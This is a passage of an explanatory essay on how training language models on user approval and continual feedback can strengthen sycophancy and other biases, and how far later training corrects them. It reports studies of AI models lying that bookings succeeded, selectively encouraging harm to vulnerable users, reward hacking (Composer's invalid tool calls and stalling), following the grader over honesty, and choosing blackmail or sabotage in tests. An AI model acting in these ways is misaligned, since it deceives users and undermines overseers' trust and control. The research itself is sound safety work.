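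Liang and colleagues then showed the simulated customers how the purchase had turned out before asking for a rating. The simulated outcome did not depend on what the assistant had said, so false promises could not improve it. Training on these later ratings raised customers' satisfaction and the value of their decisions. The assistant now truthfully said that none of the products had an 8K screen. It also became more truthful on a general test unrelated to shopping, while training on immediate ratings made it less truthful there than before.

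A real shop could get some of this benefit by asking for ratings a few weeks after delivery. By then, a customer will probably have noticed that their screen is not 8K, but may still not know that the shop also sold a better one for less.

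## What happens when user approval is the reward

Most products collect approval immediately rather than weeks later, as a thumbs-up or a heart beneath an answer, and some developers use it as a reward in training. Approval is a useful proxy reward because people tend to like answers that help them, but they also like to hear that they are right. Training for approval can therefore strengthen a bias even if every rating is sincere, unlike the polite thanks that misled Kongsilp's shopping assistant.

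### How much weight approval can bear

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to confirm something false. The developer gives each possible answer two scores, a main reward for accuracy and usefulness and an approval score for how much the user will like it. An honest correction gets 1.0 on the main reward and 0.4 on approval, while an agreeable answer gets 0.7 and 0.8. If approval has weight w, the totals are 1.0 + 0.4w for the correction and 0.7 + 0.8w for the agreeable answer. The totals are equal when w is 0.75, and above that weight training favours the agreeable answer.

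The last column of this table uses the idealised formula from Shapira and colleagues, with a training strength β of 5 and a model that gave the two answers equally often before training.

| Weight on approval | Honest correction | Agreeable answer | Agreeable share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 38% |
| 0.75 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 62% |
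| 1.5 | 1.60 | 1.90 | 82% |

Rewarding approval does some harm even when its weight is well below the threshold. At a weight of 0.5, the honest answer still scores higher, but the model agrees with the user about twice as often as it would without the approval score. Stronger training makes the change more abrupt. If β were 50, the model would give the agreeable answer less than 1% of the time at a weight of 0.5 and more than 99% of the time at a weight of 1.

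The threshold also differs from question to question. If the user is attached to the false belief and would give the correction only 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.5. A weight of 0.6 would then favour honesty on the first question and agreement on the second. Real preferences also vary between questions. In votes by Chatbot Arena users, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the gap in favour of more agreeable answers grew from 7.8 percentage points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high. Among crowdworkers in another dataset, the gap shrank from 12.5 points to 2.9 as the stakes rose.

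For some biases the threshold is zero. The main reward is the same for ten equally good face creams, so if customers are happier to see a famous name, any weight on approval will favour the famous brand.

### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which approval was the only reward. It started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to avoid harmful answers. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. Training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the updated model then talked to more simulated users.

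In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip but got an error message that the user could not see. Users gave it poor ratings when it admitted the failure, so the model learned to tell users that the booking had gone through. In another, users asked for support with plans such as taking drugs or stealing and rated encouragement highly, so the model learned to encourage them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights.

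These results partly reflect how Williams and colleagues designed their users, and the researchers themselves call one of their four settings unrealistic. These objections are weaker for a further experiment, in which they changed the therapy-style conversations so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and gave them that encouragement, while it gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

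A bias this selective is easy to miss. A random sample of 50 users has a 36% chance of including none of the vulnerable 2%. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data, improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy-style conversations, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. The second used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, and it stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

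The study had no real users, so it could not show how many people reward harmful answers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because the model confirmed a delusion. Conversations most often distorted users' beliefs through sycophantic validation. These results show that serious cases can be too rare to affect an average rating, but not that training on approval caused them. People who later regret following a chatbot's advice may also never return to say so.

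### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. It was then the standard model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the influence of the model's main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The same thing happens in the upper rows of the table, where the reward for honesty stays the same but approval cancels more and more of it.

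OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model looked good before release. The company also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of users given the new version with those of users who kept the old one. Users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none specifically reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for it. The company went ahead because users had reacted positively.

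The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this fault. It relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between answers, so a bias that users liked would improve the test result as well as the reward. The test could not catch such a bias, just as the AI judges in Asadolahi and colleagues' study could not catch a bias they shared.

OpenAI watched early use and user feedback for two days and had concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Real use exposed the problem quickly, but the thumbs-up reward did not correct it, and the model was withdrawn because people at OpenAI decided that its behaviour was wrong.

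OpenAI's explanation of the cause is an assessment, not the result of an isolated experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. To measure the effect of the thumbs-up reward, OpenAI would have had to train the same model with and without it. Memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

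OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to hold back a model for bad behaviour even if its A/B results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. The *GPT‑5 system card* later reported significant advances in minimizing sycophancy.

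### Changing only the weight

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) ran something closer to the missing experiment. They trained a reward model to predict which of the company's chatbot answers would get a heart from users. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on this prediction, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

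| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only the weight differed, so Han and colleagues could attribute these changes to the approval reward. The increases started from a very low base. About one answer in 1,000 got a heart, and this rose to about 1.28 in 1,000 at the highest weight.

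People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. Training on hearts therefore taught the models to say goodbye, and the version with the highest weight sometimes did so repeatedly to users who had not finished. Both versions trained on hearts also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

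The reward model also had faults that could matter more: it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. The experiment shows that rewarding approval can exaggerate habits users like. It does not show that sycophancy increased, because Han and colleagues did not measure whether the chatbot agreed with more false claims.

Training on human preferences doesn't always make a model much more sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models before and after their developers trained them on comparisons between answers. Sycophancy rose in four of nine before-and-after comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and most of the sycophancy was already present after the earlier fine-tuning. In one model, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose more, from 82% to 94%, in a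 later stage that rewarded answers a program could verify. These models learned from prepared collections of answers, not from the reactions of people using a product.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

The best case for correction through use comes from the coding tool Cursor, whose developer retrains its model, Composer, about every five hours. According to Jackson and colleagues, in each cycle the company collects billions of tokens from use of the current version and uses the resulting rewards to adjust all of the model's weights. It then checks that the new version does no worse on a set of tests, and releases it.

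Programmers can usually judge an answer better than most chatbot users. They can run the code, and they usually respond within an hour. Cursor also looks at what they do with the code. An edit that stays in a project is better evidence of quality than praise, though people can keep bad code without noticing the problems.

The company reports these results from an A/B test of Composer 1.5, published in March 2026:

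| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that users keep | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These improvements are modest, and the company reported them itself, without sample sizes or margins of error. The figures measure how well Composer does its job, not whether it lost a particular bias.

Composer also learned to exploit two flaws in the reward. The first involved tool calls, the commands with which the model reads files or runs programs. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so these calls brought no penalty. Suppose a success earned +1 and a failure −1. On a task that the model would complete 20% of the time, a real attempt would earn −0.6 on average, which is worse than having the example discarded. Composer therefore began to make invalid calls on tasks where it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this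 by counting invalid calls as failures.

The second flaw was that Composer could avoid losing points by not writing code. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so it learned to put off risky ones by asking the user to clarify the request. Asking is sensible when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. Cursor's monitoring showed a steep fall in the share of responses that included edits, and the company changed the reward to stabilise that share.

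Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to hide. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but in a real product, people who need working code complain, which alerts the company to the trick. This is a good argument for problems that annoy users or show up in the company's statistics, as a collapse in editing does. It is much weaker for flattery, which pleases the people who would have to report it. In Cursor's case too, engineers had to find out what the model was exploiting and rewrite the reward rules, because the feedback loop did not correct them on its own.

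### Models that side with the grader

Fixing the reward may not be enough if a model has learned something more general from it. A model rewarded for honesty in training could learn to be honest, or it could learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. It would behave the same either way as long as the grader rewarded honesty.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell whether a model cares about what its developers want or follows its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run and fine-tuned two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents claimed that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. For the other, they claimed the reverse. A model that cared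 only about what its developers wanted should be more honest in the first case, while one that followed the grader should be more honest in the second.

Both copies then took a test in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the task only by using it. These are the shares of cases in which they broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
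|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was highly honest when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, and highly dishonest when it had learned the opposite. A test in which models could falsify reports gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Their choices changed much less when the documents described a conflict between any two of the other three. This makes it less likely that the later versions had just become better at absorbing documents.

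The evidence comes from a single training run and from versions of o3 without safety training. On two of the four main coding tests, the rise was small or uncertain. The grader was an automated program, so the study does not show that models trained on users' thumbs-ups learn to side with those users.

If models adjust their behaviour to how they expect to be graded, correcting the reward could hide a bias instead of removing it. For example, a developer might start to penalise flattery, and the model would stop flattering users wherever it expected the penalty. The flattery could return in conversations that the model took to be ungraded, or graded by users alone.

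### Better and later signals

Many researchers and developers would blame these problems on bad rewards and argue that a reward closer to what users really want would correct biases instead of strengthening them. The best evidence for this comes from a study of 200 people by Liang and colleagues. Each participant used one of two shopping assistants to look for a product with a particular feature in an imaginary store. Liang and colleagues had already trained both assistants on simulated customers, one using ratings given right after the conversation and the other using ratings given after the customer learned how the purchase had turned out.

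| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally at first, so an A/B test based on immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between them. But one led people to make decisions that were, on average, worse than buying nothing. The timing of the ratings used in training had a large effect.

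However, the researchers told every buyer whether the product had the required feature. In ordinary use, many people never find out that an answer was wrong. Suppose that users in the worked example score the answers a month later. Those who have discovered the truth give the honest correction 0.9 and the agreeable answer 0.3, while the rest still give 0.4 and 0.8. If 20% have discovered the truth, the honest correction averages 0.5 and the agreeable answer 0.7, and the safe weight on approval doubles from 0.75 to 1.5. Approval favours the honest correction only if more than 40% have discovered the truth. Later ratings therefore help most with mistakes that users discover through normal use, such as a missing feature, and least with beliefs that they never have reason to check.

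Developers can also try to correct the reward model directly. *One Bias After Another* (2026) identified a direction in reward models' internal activity that separates agreement with a user's suggested answer from disagreement, and removed its influence. In one model, on one set of questions, wrong suggestions overturned correct preferences 37% of the time before the change and 16% after it. In another, the rate fell from 50% to 36% on general knowledge but rose from 76% to 89% on mathematics.

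Return visits are a longer-term signal that needs no rating. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave hearts to a larger share of answers on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. But they warn that this behaviour is harder to predict from individual answers, which makes it harder to use as a reward. It is also still a proxy, since someone may return to a chatbot because its advice turned out well or because it always takes their side.

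## Whether continual training can undo what earlier training set

If a developer found a reward without these faults, one that always scored the unbiased answer higher, training would push the model in the right direction. How far the model moved would still depend on the network, because new training starts from the weights that earlier training left.

### Overwriting old lessons

Early research on continual learning mostly dealt with networks that changed too much. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses one skill while learning another. For example, suppose a network's output is w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> and both weights are 1, so it correctly outputs 2 when both inputs are 1. A new task requires an output of 0 when x<sub>1</sub> is 1 and x<sub>2</sub> is 0. Only w<sub>1</sub> affects that output,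 so training lowers w<sub>1</sub> to 0 and leaves w<sub>2</sub> at 1. The network now incorrectly outputs 1 on the old task. Weights of 0 and 2 would have been right for both tasks, but training only on the new one doesn't raise w<sub>2</sub>.

A bias could disappear in the same way. The old answer in the example could represent a correct sum or a stereotype, and training would overwrite either. But what a network forgets depends on which weights the new task uses, so a developer can't count on forgetting to remove errors and leave skills intact. Developers usually try to prevent forgetting, for instance by mixing old examples into the new data. If those examples contain the bias, training reinforces it along with everything else.

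### Networks that stop learning

A network can also get worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024), citing experiments by Dohare and colleagues, names this and catastrophic forgetting as the reasons neural networks still struggle with continual learning.

*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) demonstrates the problem with thousands of tasks made from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A network learned the tasks one after another. The experiment measured whether it could learn a late task as well as an early one, not whether it still remembered the first task. Its ability to learn declined, sometimes severely. The proposed remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one step to ordinary training: a few of the network's units are given fresh starting weights as training continues.

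In reinforcement learning, a related problem is that an agent can train so heavily on its first experiences that it learns less from later ones. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests a crude remedy for this bias. The researchers periodically replaced some or all of the agent's weights with random ones, kept its stored record of past experience, and let it train again. These resets improved performance on a wide range of tasks, whereas two standard protections against overfitting would not have overcome the bias. On a task where the agent had no such bias, making a simulated cheetah run, its performance dropped after each reset but recovered within a few thousand steps.

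The agent had the same stored experience before and after a reset. It had evidently already collected useful data, but its old weights had kept it from learning what it could from that data. This is a closer parallel than most to the German forecasters whose first year in the industry affected their predictions for decades. An agent that has recovered from a reset also behaves better, so it collects better data, which helps it further.

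Replacing a large language model's weights with fresh random ones would erase most of what it learned in months of pretraining. These experiments also used image classifiers and agents in simulated environments, so it is uncertain whether language models lose plasticity to the same degree.

### A penalty for changing

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, they often subtract a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. Let p(y) be the earlier model's probability of giving answer y to some question, q(y) the new model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

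Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/p(y)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new model from the earlier one, and β sets how much the divergence costs. The best possible new model is

q*(y) = p(y) e<sup>r(y)/β</sup> / Z,

where Z is the sum of p(y) e<sup>r(y)/β</sup> over all answers and makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute q* into the objective, which becomes β ln Z minus β times the divergence of q from q*. Only the divergence depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals q*.

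Shapira and colleagues' formula for sycophancy has the same form, except that their β measures how strongly training optimizes for reward, so it corresponds to 1/β here. The formula also resembles Bayesian learning, with the earlier model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose the earlier model gives a biased answer 90% of the time and an unbiased one 10% of the time, and the unbiased answer earns 1 more reward. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the unbiased answer by e, and its share rises only to 23%. At β = 0.2 it multiplies them by e<sup>5</sup>, or about 148, and the share reaches 94%. The result depends just as much on how strong the bias was:

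| Unbiased share before training | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 94% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 13% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model can remain heavily biased even after training worked exactly as designed and all the feedback was correct. More of the same feedback would not help, because the scores are already the best the objective allows.

If the developer measures the penalty from the latest version instead of the original, the odds multiply again at each update. At β = 1, the unbiased share rises from 10% to 23%, 45%, 69%, 86% and 94%, so five updates achieve as much as one with a much weaker penalty. At Cursor's pace of an update every five hours, that would take about a day. But the model can drift as far from the original as the rewards push it, and if the reward favours flattery, flattery compounds in the same way.

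### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Reinforcement learning seems to keep a model close to its earlier self even without a penalty for drifting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on example answers. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights in mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. The reinforcement learning rewarded only success. They trained dozens of versions with each method, then tested them on earlier abilities, such as general knowledge and coding for the language model.

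Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on examples could both teach the new tasks. With reinforcement learning, the old skills hardly changed as the new one improved, while fine-tuning consistently made the models lose some of what they had known. The loss was steepest with mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp drop in other skills.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a much smaller version of the problem. They trained a network to recognise clothes and to tell odd from even handwritten digits, then trained it further on the digits alone. When shown an even digit, the network could answer with any even digit, so many different sets of answers were equally correct. How much it forgot about clothes depended on how far its answers about digits had moved from those of the earlier network, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In this small network, a simple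 curve based on the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for only 34% to 58%. In the language models, such a curve accounted for 71%.

Reinforcement learning changes a model's answers less than fine-tuning does because it trains the model on answers it already produces, while fine-tuning uses answers from another source, however unlikely the model was to give them. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation against another, that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it also learns from failed answers. Models trained on their own answers forgot less whether or not the training included failed ones. The researchers also worked out which correct labels were closest to what the small network already did, and fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

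They also prove that, under idealised conditions and with a reward of either 1 or 0, this kind of reinforcement learning ends at the model closest to the starting point among those that always succeed. If the network's design permits it, that final model drops the old model's failed outputs and multiplies the probabilities of its successful ones by the same factor.

In the idealised case, this necessarily protects old biases along with old skills. Suppose a shopping assistant recommends a suitable cream from a famous brand 45% of the time, a suitable cream from an unknown brand 30% of the time, and an unsuitable product otherwise. Training that rewards any suitable cream changes these shares to 60%, 40% and zero. The success rate rises from 75% to 100%, but the famous brand still gets 60% of the successful recommendations, as it did before training.

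Shenfeld and colleagues did not measure bias, so this is a prediction from their theorem. Their experiments also used fairly small models, and they say they don't know whether the pattern holds for the largest ones. Still, a method that leaves unrelated abilities almost unchanged probably would not reliably remove unrelated prejudices. Fine-tuning on examples that divide recommendations evenly could remove the preference for famous brands, though it might damage other abilities.

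### Recent lessons come undone first

Under continual training, a correction also has to survive the updates that soon follow it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models tend to revert towards what they learned in pretraining. They compare the datasets a model has learned from to springs joined end to end, where a pull stretches the weakest spring most. In their theory, a little further training worsens the model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as the training in good behaviour, the model's fit to the good-behaviour data would worsen on the order of 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

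In one experiment, Ji and colleagues trained two models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe replies, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The versions trained on more safe replies started out safer but deteriorated faster, and ended up less safe than the others. The decline then slowed, which the researchers interpret as the model returning to near its pretrained state. Larger models and models with more pretraining deteriorated faster at first.

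In another experiment, the researchers saved copies of a model at three points in its fine-tuning and trained the copies on each other's answers. Training a later copy to imitate an earlier one produced a lower error than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

This evidence is too weak to establish the theory. The error in imitating a set of answers depends partly on how predictable they are, so the earlier copies' answers may have been easier to imitate just because they were more predictable. And training on unsafe replies makes a model unsafe whatever its pretraining was like. Training on neutral data would be a better test of whether a model returns to its earlier behavior by itself.

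However, a result from OpenAI suggests that further training can undo the effects of earlier training. Betley and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes and found that it also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced this with 6,000 coding examples and then tried to reverse it. After further training on only 120 examples of secure code, malicious answers fell to 0.1% on their test. Training on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%.

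The two results can be reconciled because in both, a small amount of training undid a recent change. The earlier state was bad in Ji and colleagues' account, whereas GPT-4o had behaved well before the OpenAI researchers' training made it misbehave. OpenAI's result therefore gives little reason to expect that 120 examples could remove a bias that dates from pretraining, as many cognitive biases seem to. The researchers also caution that light retraining may not fix other kinds of misbehaviour.

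A model may behave well after retraining even though the cause of its bad behaviour remains. Wang and colleagues found patterns in GPT-4o's internal activity that matched unpleasant characters, and could make the model malicious by strengthening them or well-behaved by weakening them. When 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the most important pattern was already more active, although the model still scored zero for malicious answers.

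In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four open models and traced them to web pages of the kind used in pretraining that contained stories about villains and domination. This suggests that fine-tuning strengthens or weakens such a pattern but doesn't remove it from the network, so later training could strengthen it again.

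The pattern is hard to block during training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes earlier attempts that penalised it. One failed when the model went through the training data a second time, and another failed because the model learned to represent the same trait differently. Removing the relevant directions entirely still blocked the pattern through a second pass.

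### How far a correction spreads

A model meets far more situations in use than any developer can train it on, so a correction is worth much more if it carries over to new ones. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, examined this at Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. They placed it in invented situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it gave in 22% of the time. They then trained it further in several ways:

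| Further training | Amount | Harmful choices in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Resisting them and explaining why | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Every example in the second row showed an AI doing the right thing in a situation much like the test, but the improvement was small. Examples that included good reasons worked far better. The advice data matched the best result with 1/28 as much text, even though in those examples the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave an opinion.

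The larger difference appeared in a separate, broader audit, where training on imitation temptations did not reduce misbehaviour and the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5's developers had included imitation temptations in its training, which largely fixed the test result without fixing the underlying fault. The model almost never chose blackmail but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models.

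Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original fault mainly to gaps in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, so when the model had to act as an agent, it seems to have fallen back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs, much of it from science fiction. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about admirable AIs changed some of what pretraining had taught it and reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

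The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit those principles more closely, the model still made harmful choices 19% of the time. Feedback from ordinary use mostly resembles the table's second row or is poorer. It shows whether an answer was good or bad in one kind of situation but rarely why, and nobody rewrites it.

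These are a company's tests of its own models, and they concern serious misconduct, which may respond to training differently from a cognitive bias or a prejudice. Anthropic's experience since then has also been mixed. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment rather than an experimental result, but Lindsey sees how the methods work in practice.

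Training on bad examples in one area can also make a model behave badly in others. In OpenAI's experiments, a version of GPT-4o trained on wrong car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health examples were wrong, though with code it took three quarters. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on another OpenAI model. A developer who retrains a model on approved work that contains many mistakes therefore risks bad behavior in other areas as well as a repeat of those mistakes.

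The reversal of emergent misalignment was uneven too. The model retrained on health advice stopped giving malicious answers but was still more likely to write insecure code than the model retrained on secure code. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, had lost the specific habit but kept some of the broader fault, so developers have to test for both.

### Unlearning a stereotype

Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk (2026), in *WarBias*, tried to remove a social bias. They collected 120 stereotypes about war veterans and people displaced within their own country, such as the claim that displaced people damage rented housing. For each stereotype, they prepared sentences in Ukrainian and English that express it, counter it, or are neutral about the same group.

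They measured bias by comparing each sentence with a copy that said "people" instead of naming the group. The stereotype score is the share of cases in which naming the group raises the probability of the stereotype more than it raises the probability of the counter-stereotype, so a score of 50% is balanced. They then trained six open models with two methods that make the stereotypes less probable. Both methods also penalise changes to the model's predictions on the neutral sentences, much like the penalty described above.

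The lesson carried over to stereotypes that the models had not trained on. The score fell in 46 of 48 cases, and in 35 of them by more than chance would explain. But a lower score is an improvement only while it is above 50%, and the training often went too far. These are some of the scores in Ukrainian:

| Model and group | Before | After BiasUnlearn | After weighted gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
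| Gemma-3-12B, veterans | 77.5% | 26.6% | 58.1% |
| MamayLM-12B, veterans | 68.7% | 22.9% | 35.0% |
| MamayLM-27B, displaced people | 54.3% | 16.4% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, displaced people | 68.9% | 66.9% | 63.7% |

Only 13 of the 48 trained models ended up closer to balance than they started. Some of the others had been nearly balanced at the start or had already preferred the counter-stereotypes, and the training pushed them further toward the counter-stereotypes. A developer could probably avoid much of this by measuring the score during training and stopping near 50%, but that requires a test of the bias itself. Makovska and colleagues leave the problem to future work.

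The models' answers to questions hardly changed. One question described two tenants and asked which had damaged the furniture, without giving enough information to tell. When MamayLM-12B had to choose between the two people in English questions like this about displaced people, it picked the one who fitted the stereotype 63.3% of the time before the training and 61.7% or 62.5% afterwards. Training can evidently change the probabilities a model assigns to sentences without changing its judgments about people.

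Neither this study nor Kutasov and colleagues' compared deliberate correction with ordinary experience on the same bias. Deliberate correction has an advantage because someone has already identified the stereotype and written down what a fairer model would say. Ordinary experience rarely pairs a stereotype with its correction. For example, if a letting agency's software turns displaced families away, the agency never finds out how they would have treated the flat.
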